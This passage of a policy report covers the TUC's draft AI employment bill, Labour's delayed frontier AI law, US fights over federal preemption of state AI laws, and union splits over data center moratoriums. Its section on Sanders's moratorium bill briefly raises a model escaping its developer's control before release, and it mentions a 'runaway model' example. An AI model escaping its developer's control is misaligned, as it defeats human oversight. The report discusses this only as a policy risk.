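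Employers could also say that British law already covers most of what the bill proposes. The TUC agrees that equality, data protection and health and safety law are useful, but relies on Allen and Masters' finding that they leave gaps. It responds to the worry that new rules would discourage innovation by arguing that businesses need the certainty of clear law and that the sandboxes leave room for experiments. The argument about certainty would be more convincing if the draft defined "unfair reliance", the phrase a dismissal case depends on.

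The TUC also cited a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults, conducted for it in April 2024, in which 86 percent opposed using AI to make firing decisions and 69 percent thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies like AI. The poll shows broad support for the principle, but YouGov did not ask whether people wanted yearly risk assessments or audits of training data, which would account for most of the cost to employers.

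### Labour's delayed frontier law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The party won, but no such law followed. On November 18, 2026, a committee of MPs wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the government's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The institute can't require developers to show it a model before release or to report an incident.

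The committee listed ten gaps and recommended ways to close each, though the government is free to reject its proposals. The gaps include the lack of legal powers to access models or halt deployment, of safety evidence before release, and of mandatory incident reports. The committee also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Together the proposals would go further than SB 53 and would cover the runaway model in the example. They also include better protection for whistleblowers, which is an obvious reason for a union to take an interest.

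Ministers had been inconsistent about whether to legislate on AI. At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at CMS, replied that this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners.

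On October 12 Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and promised that working people would never have to bear the cost of the change. He argued that laws need people to enforce them, recalling that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The TUC draft is open to the same criticism, because it creates no inspectorate and relies mostly on dismissed workers and their unions to bring cases.

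The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, but he announced no domestic bill on frontier AI. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards before introducing its own AI legislation.

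Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier law more directly on December 6. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

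Reynolds's objection, the government's main argument for delaying a frontier AI law, is reasonable in a country that builds few frontier models, because American companies could release new ones in Britain later or not at all. It is a much weaker reason to delay the TUC's bill, which regulates employers, because a company can't move a Coventry warehouse abroad to avoid consulting its workers.

The TUC's view of the frontier proposals is unclear. A British frontier bill would make it clearer, because unions would have a text to support, try to amend or ignore.

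### What has happened to the TUC's proposals

No clause of the draft appears to have become law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did change the rules on automated decisions by revising Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes. The act lets people ask for human intervention in significant decisions, but only those made without meaningful human involvement. The Coventry manager's quick approval might or might not count as meaningful involvement. Under the TUC draft, that question would not matter, because the software had supported the decision.

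By the summer of 2026, labor's allies in Parliament were frustrated. On June 8, John McDonnell, one of the MPs who had backed Whitley's bill, hosted a meeting of freelance members of the National Union of Journalists. The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments." He pointed to the TUC's draft and asked how the union might refine and advance it.

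The closest the government has come to the draft is a consultation on technology that monitors workers. Labour had promised in its *Plan to Make Work Pay* that employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives, with a view to agreement, before introducing surveillance technology. On September 28, 2026, the TUC welcomed the consultation. The TUC's *Make Work Pay* (2026) cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70 percent of whom had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology.

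The promise resembles the draft's clause on union consultation but goes slightly further, because it also mentions negotiation. However, it covers only cameras, trackers and other monitoring, while the TUC wanted a say over any AI system that helps decide who gets hired, paid or dismissed.

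## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Since the spring of 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding existing laws or preventing states from passing new ones. American unions have opposed each attempt, usually alongside AI safety groups.

### One clause, two kinds of law

The first attempt at preemption was a clause in the House version of the 2025 budget bill. According to Center for American Progress Action, the advocacy arm of a liberal think tank, it would have stopped states from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause could therefore have voided both frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, which regulates models, and workplace laws such as SB 947, which regulates automated decision systems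 and uses that term. It could also have voided state rules on data centers, while leaving states free to pass laws that helped the industry.

A federal clause preempting state AI laws would hurt both a union with no opinion about rogue AI and a safety group with no interest in workplace bills, so they can oppose it together without agreeing on anything else. Opposition to preemption is therefore weak evidence that unions and safety groups share aims. Better evidence would be the reasons they gave, whether they signed the same letters, and what they might accept in exchange for giving up state laws.

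Unions also need state law because their contracts cover few workers. "In the absence of law, you're doing it contract by contract," Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union AFT, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). She said only about 10 percent of American workers have a union.

Few of the groups opposing preemption object to federal AI law itself. They want it to work like the federal minimum wage, which sets a floor and lets California require more. Preemption makes the federal rule a ceiling, or leaves no rule if Congress doesn't write one.

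### The ten-year moratorium

The Republican budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without putting new safety duties on AI companies in their place. In May 2025 the AFL-CIO asked House members to remove the clause. Its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* argued that one of the clause's two exceptions was too narrow to save any real protection. The other exception spared state laws that carried criminal penalties, which the federation thought would leave states with nothing but a "sledgehammer". California's SB 53 and SB 947, neither of which had passed at the time, both ended up relying on civil penalties. To keep laws like them, California might have had to prosecute companies for filing a late incident report or skipping a human review.

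On June 18 the federation sent senators a similar letter, this time co-signed by other labor organizations. The Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* lists 29 signatories besides the AFL-CIO, while the text published by the AFL-CIO (2025) lists 32. The three extra names are Actors' Equity, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the Iron Workers, who probably signed after the first press release went out. Both counts exceed the number of separate unions, because three of the signatories are departments of the AFL-CIO and the flight attendants' union belongs to the CWA.

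The letter gives examples from its signatories' industries: secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules, generative AI that copies performers' likenesses, and employers that monitor warehouse workers in bathrooms. It comes closest to the safety groups' concerns when it says, as those groups often do, that AI systems are changing fast and "it is difficult to predict what they will be capable of". But the harms it then names are surveillance, automated firing, manipulated prices and wages, deepfakes, disinformation and careless experiments with automation. It does not mention loss of control or bioweapons, although SAG-AFTRA, one of the signatories, had warned Governor Newsom about bioweapons nine months earlier.

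Six construction unions, including the electricians and the Iron Workers, also signed the joint letter. The moratorium might have helped their members by removing state restrictions on data centers, so their signatures are some evidence of real opposition. That evidence is weak, though, because signing a joint letter commits a union to little and the moratorium was already unpopular in both parties.

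At the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that cut the preemption period from ten years to five. Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, told senators that the new text was worse in one important respect. It would have blocked even long-standing common law, the rules that judges have built up through past cases, where enforcing it against AI put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on a company. Someone suing an AI company for negligence might first have had to argue over whether the lawsuit was too burdensome.

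Safety groups had as much reason as unions to dislike this. If a model contributed to a disaster in a state with no AI law, a negligence suit would be one of the few ways to make its developer pay. Calemine's letter, however, discussed fraud, invasions of privacy and negligence in general, and did not raise the point about disasters.

Congress also tried to use money to make the ban palatable. According to the Union Label and Service Trades Department, another branch of the AFL-CIO, the later version made a state's federal broadband funding depend on its compliance. A state could in principle have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

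On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Unions had asked for this, but so had governors, state legislators and attorneys general of both parties, and such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of any one lobby's influence. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, also campaigned against the moratorium. Neither signed the union letters, which don't mention safety groups. Staff may well have talked privately, but the letters suggest that the unions and safety groups lobbied separately.

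### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

Preemption came back within months. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, describes reports from November 17 that House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Three days later, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler urged House members to reject the idea. In her letter, published by the AFL-CIO (2025), she cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development.

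That is a stronger statement than anything in the June letter, because safety groups have long been willing to accept slower development and the industry has not. But Shuler used the poll to show that voters disliked preemption, and did not ask Congress to slow development. The defense bill released on December 7 left preemption out.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of this preemption without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so his December order relied mainly on lawsuits. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light national regulation. Those challenges could target both frontier AI laws and workplace laws. Unions complained that the order offered no federal protection in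 place of the state laws it attacked, an objection that also applies from a safety group's point of view.

Despite the threat, states were regulating AI increasingly often by June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California passed SB 947 that summer.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal AI law, asking Congress to overturn state AI rules and speed up permits for data centers. Union leaders told Bloomberg Government that both would hurt workers. The framework left out workplace safety and discrimination, and Bloomberg Government's account describes no duties for frontier developers, so neither unions nor safety groups had much reason to bargain over it.

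Performers were the exception, because the framework asked Congress to ban unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, which is close to what SAG-AFTRA has sought through the NO FAKES Act. A bill like this would give SAG-AFTRA something it badly wants but override state laws that other unions support. SAG-AFTRA was negotiating a contract at the time and declined to comment on the framework, so its reaction is unknown. Unions might have to settle their disagreement over such a bill before it became clear how well they work with safety groups.

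### The Great American AI Act

The most serious proposal came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the sponsors argued that only a law written by both parties would last and that the country needed more uniform rules.

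The draft would require frontier developers to report on their work and submit to third-party audits. It also includes whistleblower protections and civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026). In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The sponsors presented the draft as a national version of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

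Safety groups had some reason to be tempted by the bipartisan federal draft. It required independent audits, which California legislators had dropped from SB 53 in the bill's last weeks. The federal alternative at the time was weak, because the government reviews of new frontier models that Trump had ordered only days earlier were ones developers could decline, according to ArcaMax. Still, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

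Unions objected for different reasons. In the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, answered the draft with "Hard no." They called it a giveaway to trillion-dollar companies at workers' expense and said it would block responsible state laws. They listed harms to workplaces, schools, hospitals and democracy but didn't discuss the quality of the audits.

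The unions' opposition to the draft is a little surprising, because the draft seemed to threaten the safety groups' state laws more than labor's. Its sponsors said states could still regulate how people deploy AI. On that reading, it would preempt SB 53 but not SB 947, which regulates how employers use software.

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June 18 letter to congressional leaders, gave the fullest argument for rejecting the draft. It concedes that the proposals on audits and enforcement are legitimate, but says Congress can pass them without taking power from the states. It also denies that anyone can separate deployment from development. If a state bars chatbots from helping users build bioweapons, the developer has to train the model not to help, and can then tell a court that the state is regulating development.

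The letter cites California's AB 1064, which would have restricted the deployment of systems that put children at risk. Critics still said it would force companies to change how they trained their models. According to the letter, even a weak argument of this kind could work, because a state attorney general with a small budget will hesitate to risk years of litigation against some of the richest companies in the world.

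The argument is convincing for laws about what a model may produce, but less so for SB 947. A manager can check time records before firing a warehouse worker without anyone retraining a model, and a court should see that. A vendor might have a stronger case against the ban on using software to infer a worker's religion or disability, because it could claim that only new training would stop its model from making such guesses. But the employer could comply by not using the guesses or not buying the product. Unions that believed the sponsors had a fair chance of keeping their main gain.

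Either they didn't trust the sponsors and the courts that far, or they also cared about state laws other than their own. The statement by Weingarten and Nelson supports both explanations. It is modest evidence that some unions, like the safety groups, want states to be able to regulate large AI companies.

The sponsors were still asking for comments when they released the draft, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a different federal law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) argues that it preempts "the few levers" that local, state and tribal authorities have over Big Tech. Unions supported it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting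 reform law* (2026). The act does not regulate frontier developers or employers' software, so it belongs to the dispute over data centers. But if AI Now is right about its effect, some unions object much less to federal preemption when it helps get projects built.

### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO has more staff working on AI than is apparent from its letters. Shuler created its Technology Institute (the Tech Institute) in 2021 to work on new technology with unions, employers, universities and government. Lorena Gonzalez of California and Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts lead the federation's task force on state bills. In fall 2025, the AFL-CIO published a national platform, the Workers First Initiative on AI.

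The Union Label and Service Trades Department summarizes the platform in six principles. Workers should have a say in how employers design and use AI, and should know when software makes decisions about them. AI must not add to discrimination. Workers should get training and fair treatment when their jobs change, and unions should be able to bargain over the technology. Lawmakers should set clear standards and protect states' authority to regulate.

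The six do not include duties on frontier developers. Shuler's November letter lists "safety" among the principles, but unions often use the word differently from safety groups. When unions wrote to the Senate in June 2025, the Transportation Trades Department's release gave "worker protections, mental health protections, and consumer data guidelines" as examples of AI safety measures. That definition of AI safety covers SB 947 but barely covers SB 53.

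The word "existential" has the same problem. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes a press conference in Sacramento on the "existential risks that AI poses to workers". The risks it lists are lost or worse jobs, unsafe workplaces and violations of privacy and civil rights. Gonzalez went further at the launch of the national platform, where she said that unregulated AI was an existential threat to "workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO, but the platform contains no demand that addresses a threat to humanity.

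The federation's requests to the states are more specific than its requests to Congress. In Sacramento, Shuler and leaders of five state federations called for laws like the bill to stop "robot-bosses" from firing people, and warned that candidates who wanted labor's support would have to back such laws. Axios reported that speakers at the AFL-CIO's June convention attacked surveillance pricing, software that monitors workers, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms. Lynch dismissed an executive order on AI from Newsom as "just more research".

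The federation has mostly asked members of Congress not to take certain actions, but individual unions have found bills they support. In September 2026, Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act. Statements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) describe a tax on technology companies that would fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Weingarten said innovation and safety were "two sides of the same coin". The policies she then praised were the tax, the fund it would support, and a role for labor in the decisions.

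This does not mean that the AFL-CIO opposes frontier duties, and its California federation registered support for SB 53. By defending the states' right to regulate AI, the national federation also defends SB 53 from federal preemption, which may help the law more than another endorsement would have. But this is a side effect of protecting the workplace laws it backs, so a federal bill that spared those laws would remove much of its reason to oppose preemption.

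### The April 2026 letter

The best evidence of cooperation between unions and safety groups is a letter that labor wrote. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to unions, delivered it to Congress in April 2026 with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress, and Workshop. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026) contains the letter's text.

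The letter is about employers' use of AI and asks for nothing from frontier developers. It praises bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labor market data without naming any. It asks a new commission of House Democrats to listen to members who know about labor protections. On preemption, it calls for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because a fixed federal standard would soon be out of date.

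Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation were among the letter's original 40 signatories. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after it had gone to Congress, but no later than May 7.

The Future of Life Institute signed the letter after Congress had received it, which required almost nothing of the institute. It could no longer change the text, and it may have just missed the deadline. Still, it endorsed a document about workplace surveillance and labor rights that included none of its own demands. Neither it nor Encode was listed as a supporter of SB 947, so signing the letter was a step toward returning the help that unions gave the frontier bills. Encode's signature is slightly better evidence of this because it came in time to be useful.

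A less generous explanation is that a safety group could have signed the letter solely for its demand that federal law set a floor for state laws, not a ceiling. That demand protects SB 53 as much as SB 947, and an organization fighting preemption would want the AFL-CIO as an ally whatever else the letter said. *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, from the newsletter The School Leader, even describes the letter as a call to reject preemption, though most of the letter concerns workers.

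A comparison of three letters shows how far the cooperation went.

| Organization | Union letter to the Senate, June 2025 | Letter on workers, April 2026 | Letter against the Great American AI Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| AFT, SEIU, CWA and AFSCME (public employees) | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| SAG-AFTRA | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Construction unions | Six signed | None listed | None listed |
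| Encode | Unions only | Signed | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Unions only | Signed after delivery | Not listed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Unions only | Not listed | Signed |
| Economic Security California Action | Unions only | Not listed | Signed |

The Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, is the clearest example of a safety group that signed the June 2026 letter alongside unions. Economic Security California Action also signed, but its main concern is corporate power.

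An organization's absence from a letter is weak evidence of its position. The AFL-CIO had issued its own statement against the Great American AI Act, so its absence from the June letter doesn't mean it liked the draft, and the same may be true of Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The organizers may not have contacted the construction unions. Still, six of those unions signed a letter about preemption in 2025, and none signed either of the 2026 letters.

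Unions and safety groups also seem to have connected through other organizations. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress convened the June letter, and a labor think tank helped lead the April one, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). When Crystal Weise, the Tech Institute's policy director, joined a panel on preemption that spring, the other groups were Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, consumer and civil rights groups that are labor's usual allies. A safety group that signs these allies' letters joins a coalition that includes unions, which takes less trust than planning a campaign directly with a union.

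### Would a strong federal law divide them?

A skeptic could say that the alliance between unions and safety groups is purely defensive and exists only because its opponents keep writing clauses that hurt all its members. The record since 2025 mostly fits this view. The alliance has helped to stop bills, and the one request for new protections, made in a letter to Congress, is vague about what they should be.

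A hypothetical bill in Congress could offer a better trade than the Great American AI Act. It would require every frontier developer to pass independent tests before releasing a model, and it would let a federal agency halt any release it thought dangerous. It would also void every state law on AI in the workplace without replacing them.

Unions would oppose giving up state AI laws in exchange for federal protection from disasters. California's labor federation needed two years to get SB 947, despite a veto, and its members would lose that law under such a trade. Their national platform doesn't mention the disasters they would be protected from. In 2026, unions rejected a draft that appeared to threaten them much less.

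Safety groups would find the decision harder. The federal bill would create a power to stop dangerous models, which is far more than they have won in any state. SB 53, for example, relies mostly on disclosure. An organization that thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people would find it hard to explain why it rejected that power to save a rule about dismissal notices. Some groups would probably accept the bill and promise to help restore the workplace laws later. Before accepting, Encode and the Future of Life Institute would have to explain why they had signed a call for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling".

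The June letter leaves some room for a deal, because it opposes removing state laws only until Congress offers "far stronger protections" in each area those laws cover. A bill with strong duties for frontier developers and nothing for workers would not meet that condition, but one that also required human review of firings nationwide might. Safety groups that wanted to keep unions as allies could make their support conditional on such a rule. But the industry's trade groups opposed that requirement in California, and safety groups might lose the frontier duties by holding out for it.

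Companies could also try to split the alliance by offering unions a bill that expressly protected state workplace laws but replaced SB 53 with something weaker. The Great American AI Act came fairly close to this if its sponsors were right about deployment, and the AFT still refused it. A written guarantee for workplace laws, perhaps with Kelly's training money attached, would be harder to refuse. SEIU and the AFT might still hold out because they distrust the companies. The construction unions would have less reason to hold out, because they have no workplace AI law of their own to protect and get a great deal of work from the same companies.

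## Data centers and the split between the building trades and other unions

Building fewer data centers would slow the development of the most powerful AI models, but it would also mean less work for electricians, plumbers and ironworkers. Frontier safety bills such as California's SB 53 do not reduce any union member's pay, so it is hard to tell whether unions would support them if members lost income. In 2026, unions split over a data center moratorium, which would halt new construction and take work away from some members. This moratorium is unrelated to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

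### Why limit buildings

Each generation of frontier models has tended to use more computing power than the last, so developers eventually need new data centers and more electricity. A government that stops construction can therefore slow a developer without first deciding which models are dangerous. It can also check compliance easily, because building sites of that size are hard to hide.

Halting data center construction is a crude method, though. Existing data centers would keep running, and a company short of computing could move chips from serving customers to training. Developers also find ways to get more from the same chips, and they could build abroad. Above all, a halt does not itself make any model safer. It gives researchers and legislators more time, which helps only if they use it well. Duties like those in SB 53 regulate developers' conduct without restricting construction.

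### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on data centers on December 16, 2025, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). He cited AI's effects on employment and on children's development. By March 25, 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced their bill, safety had become the leading argument. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez began with more familiar harms, including surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, before she mentioned "existential harm".

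The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop data center construction and upgrades, including work already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or server racks that draw very large amounts of power, even if it doesn't run AI. The halt would last until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly lifted it.

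| Concern | Examples in the bill's findings | What the new laws must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity; the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training | Federal approval of AI products before release |
| Jobs | Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Policies to prevent displacement; a public share of AI companies' wealth |
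| Energy and local costs | A Meta site in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans | No higher bills, environmental harm or subsidies; a local right to refuse |
| Construction work | None | Union jobs with prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which set terms for a whole site |

Some of these concerns could be addressed without halting construction. To protect households from higher electric bills, for example, Congress could make data centers pay for their own power and still let them be built. A halt serves the safety concern more directly, because a shortage of computing power slows the development of AI models. It might also give workers more time to adjust. For the other aims, a halt would mostly be a way to pressure Congress to act.

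The safety condition requires approval before release, but a dangerous model could escape its developer's control earlier, while only the company's staff are using it. SB 53 at least requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. Sanders's bill addresses construction abroad by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Since few countries, if any, have such laws, the ban would stop most of these exports. Sanders has a separate bill on superintelligence.

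The moratorium bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), but more than 100 communities had already passed their own moratoriums when Sanders announced it. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, and Texas paused new grid connections soon afterward, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in July.

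Few of these opponents seem to be thinking about rogue AI. They mostly object to electricity costs, water use and noise, and in some places to tax breaks, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. A safety group that joined them would gain many allies, but those allies might leave once the data center covered its own costs.

### What the work is worth

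Data centers account for only about 2.3 percent of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but they are the part that is growing. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential spending in June was down nearly 8 percent from a year earlier.

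Some local unions now depend on the data center boom. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports union officials' estimates that data centers provide at least 40 percent of members' hours in the Columbus, Ohio, area and at least half for Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), around Washington, D.C. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants closed, but it was assembling a class of more than 200 when Levy wrote.

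The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the United Association (UA), says its members work on over 90 percent of the country's data center projects. That figure comes from the union's own survey and doesn't mean union members do 90 percent of the work. A contractors' association told Levy that the union share of labor on data centers is probably close to the share in commercial construction generally, about a third.

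A moratorium would hit these workers quickly because construction jobs end when the building is finished. Members count on their union to find them the next job, and without one they are "basically on unemployment", the labor researcher Todd Vachon told Bloomberg Law. Their benefits also depend on the hours they work. Hutsell (2026), in *The time is now to embrace data centers*, tells fellow Boilermakers that the work supports their pensions and health fund as well as their pay. He backs data centers only if union labor builds them.

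### Agreements with AI companies

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI on March 11, 2026. NABTU (2026) says the two will work together on apprenticeships, labor standards and building-site safety, as well as "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment, according to GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth*. NABTU's unions and their contractors spend $2.5 billion a year on training, so the grant can't have mattered much, and the unions were attracted by the work. OpenAI estimated that its plans would need about 20 percent more skilled tradespeople than exist.

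The first project under the agreement is The Barn, a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program. NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) says all 14 unions will build it under a national labor agreement and it should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices. More than 700 Michigan trades workers had contributed to the project by June 1, when Oracle and its partners held a celebration there (Oracle, 2026).

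Other companies followed. Microsoft announced an expanded partnership with NABTU in April (*Putting AI to work with the building trades*, 2026), and Meta began its own in August (Compton, *Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America’s AI infrastructure boom*, 2026).

The companies get political help from the unions as well as skilled labor. A union member who lives nearby can defend a project at a council meeting more persuasively than an executive. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that this was part of what the unions offered: "It's helpful to have us in the room."

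The American Infrastructure Alliance, founded in September 2026, organizes that help on a larger scale. Its backers include OpenAI, the investors Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the IBEW, the UA, the Iron Workers, the sheet metal workers and the insulators also joined. The alliance plans to campaign in seven states for data center standards that would head off moratoriums. In its own Ohio poll, 67 percent of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent had a favorable one.

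### The argument among unions

In April about half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders as he called for the moratorium, but Bloomberg Law found that only two of them said outright that they wanted a slowdown. National Nurses United endorsed the bill, and its co-president Jamie Brown called the growth of data centers a public health, environmental and workers' rights crisis. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union said "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place", but her union has not endorsed it. Both leaders worried about employers using AI to watch or replace workers, and Brown also feared for patients.

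The IBEW responded in May with a memo asking its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. The union said a ban would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers" and wanted Congress to support strong labor standards instead. Sanders's bill already requires such standards, including apprenticeships and prevailing wages, but only for construction after the halt, which doesn't help electricians who need work during it.

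The dispute reached the newspapers in August, when Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the electricians' Local 26, wrote in the *New York Times* that people should support data centers if they wanted to keep streaming movies, banking online and "conversing with A.I. chatbots". Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* in September. He argued that labor must unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible, according to Mills Rodrigo.

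Slaiman is right that people who dislike data centers use them all day, but his examples mostly concern the ordinary internet, and Sanders's bill would still allow many data centers that don't run AI at scale. Turner focuses on the purpose of the new data centers. An office worker replaced by AI would take little comfort in knowing that union members wired the building. The problem with Turner's position is that he asks one group of workers to give up jobs they have now to protect another group's jobs from a threat of uncertain size.

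Mark McManus, the UA's president, doubts that such a sacrifice would achieve anything. If his union refused the work, he told Levy, "the data centers would still be getting built". He probably understates his union's power. Nonunion contractors could take over many projects, but the union has members on nine projects in ten and the industry is short of skilled labor, so a refusal could delay a good deal of construction. It would also mean giving up the market share McManus values.

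Unions with few construction members have been cautious too. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT attended Sanders's event but told reporters in May, "We did not call for the moratorium." She said the AFT wanted "protections and safeguards" and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family". One AFT affiliate, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed the moratorium. The AFT runs a training program for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have made it less willing to confront those companies. But Weingarten's stated reason is believable on its own, because the building trades strongly opposed the moratorium and the teachers had little to gain from publicly breaking with them.

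A delegate at AFSCME, the public employees' union, proposed a resolution that takes a middle course. *Data Centers* says the union and its affiliates should consider supporting state and local moratoriums "as appropriate", to allow time to study the effects. It does not mention a national halt.

### The AFL-CIO's compromise

The AFL-CIO settled its position at its June convention. Its *Resolution 7* (2026) demands that union labor build, operate and maintain data centers and the infrastructure that powers them. It says the centers should pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and that fair taxes should depend on each state's circumstances. It also says operators should be open about their projects and deal with unions and local communities. The resolution does not mention a moratorium.

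A separate section on AI has a much angrier tone. It accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies" and says working people should decide "how and whether" companies develop AI. A safety group could endorse that language, but the eight principles that follow would not require developers to test models for catastrophic risks, and neither would those in the federation's 2025 platform.

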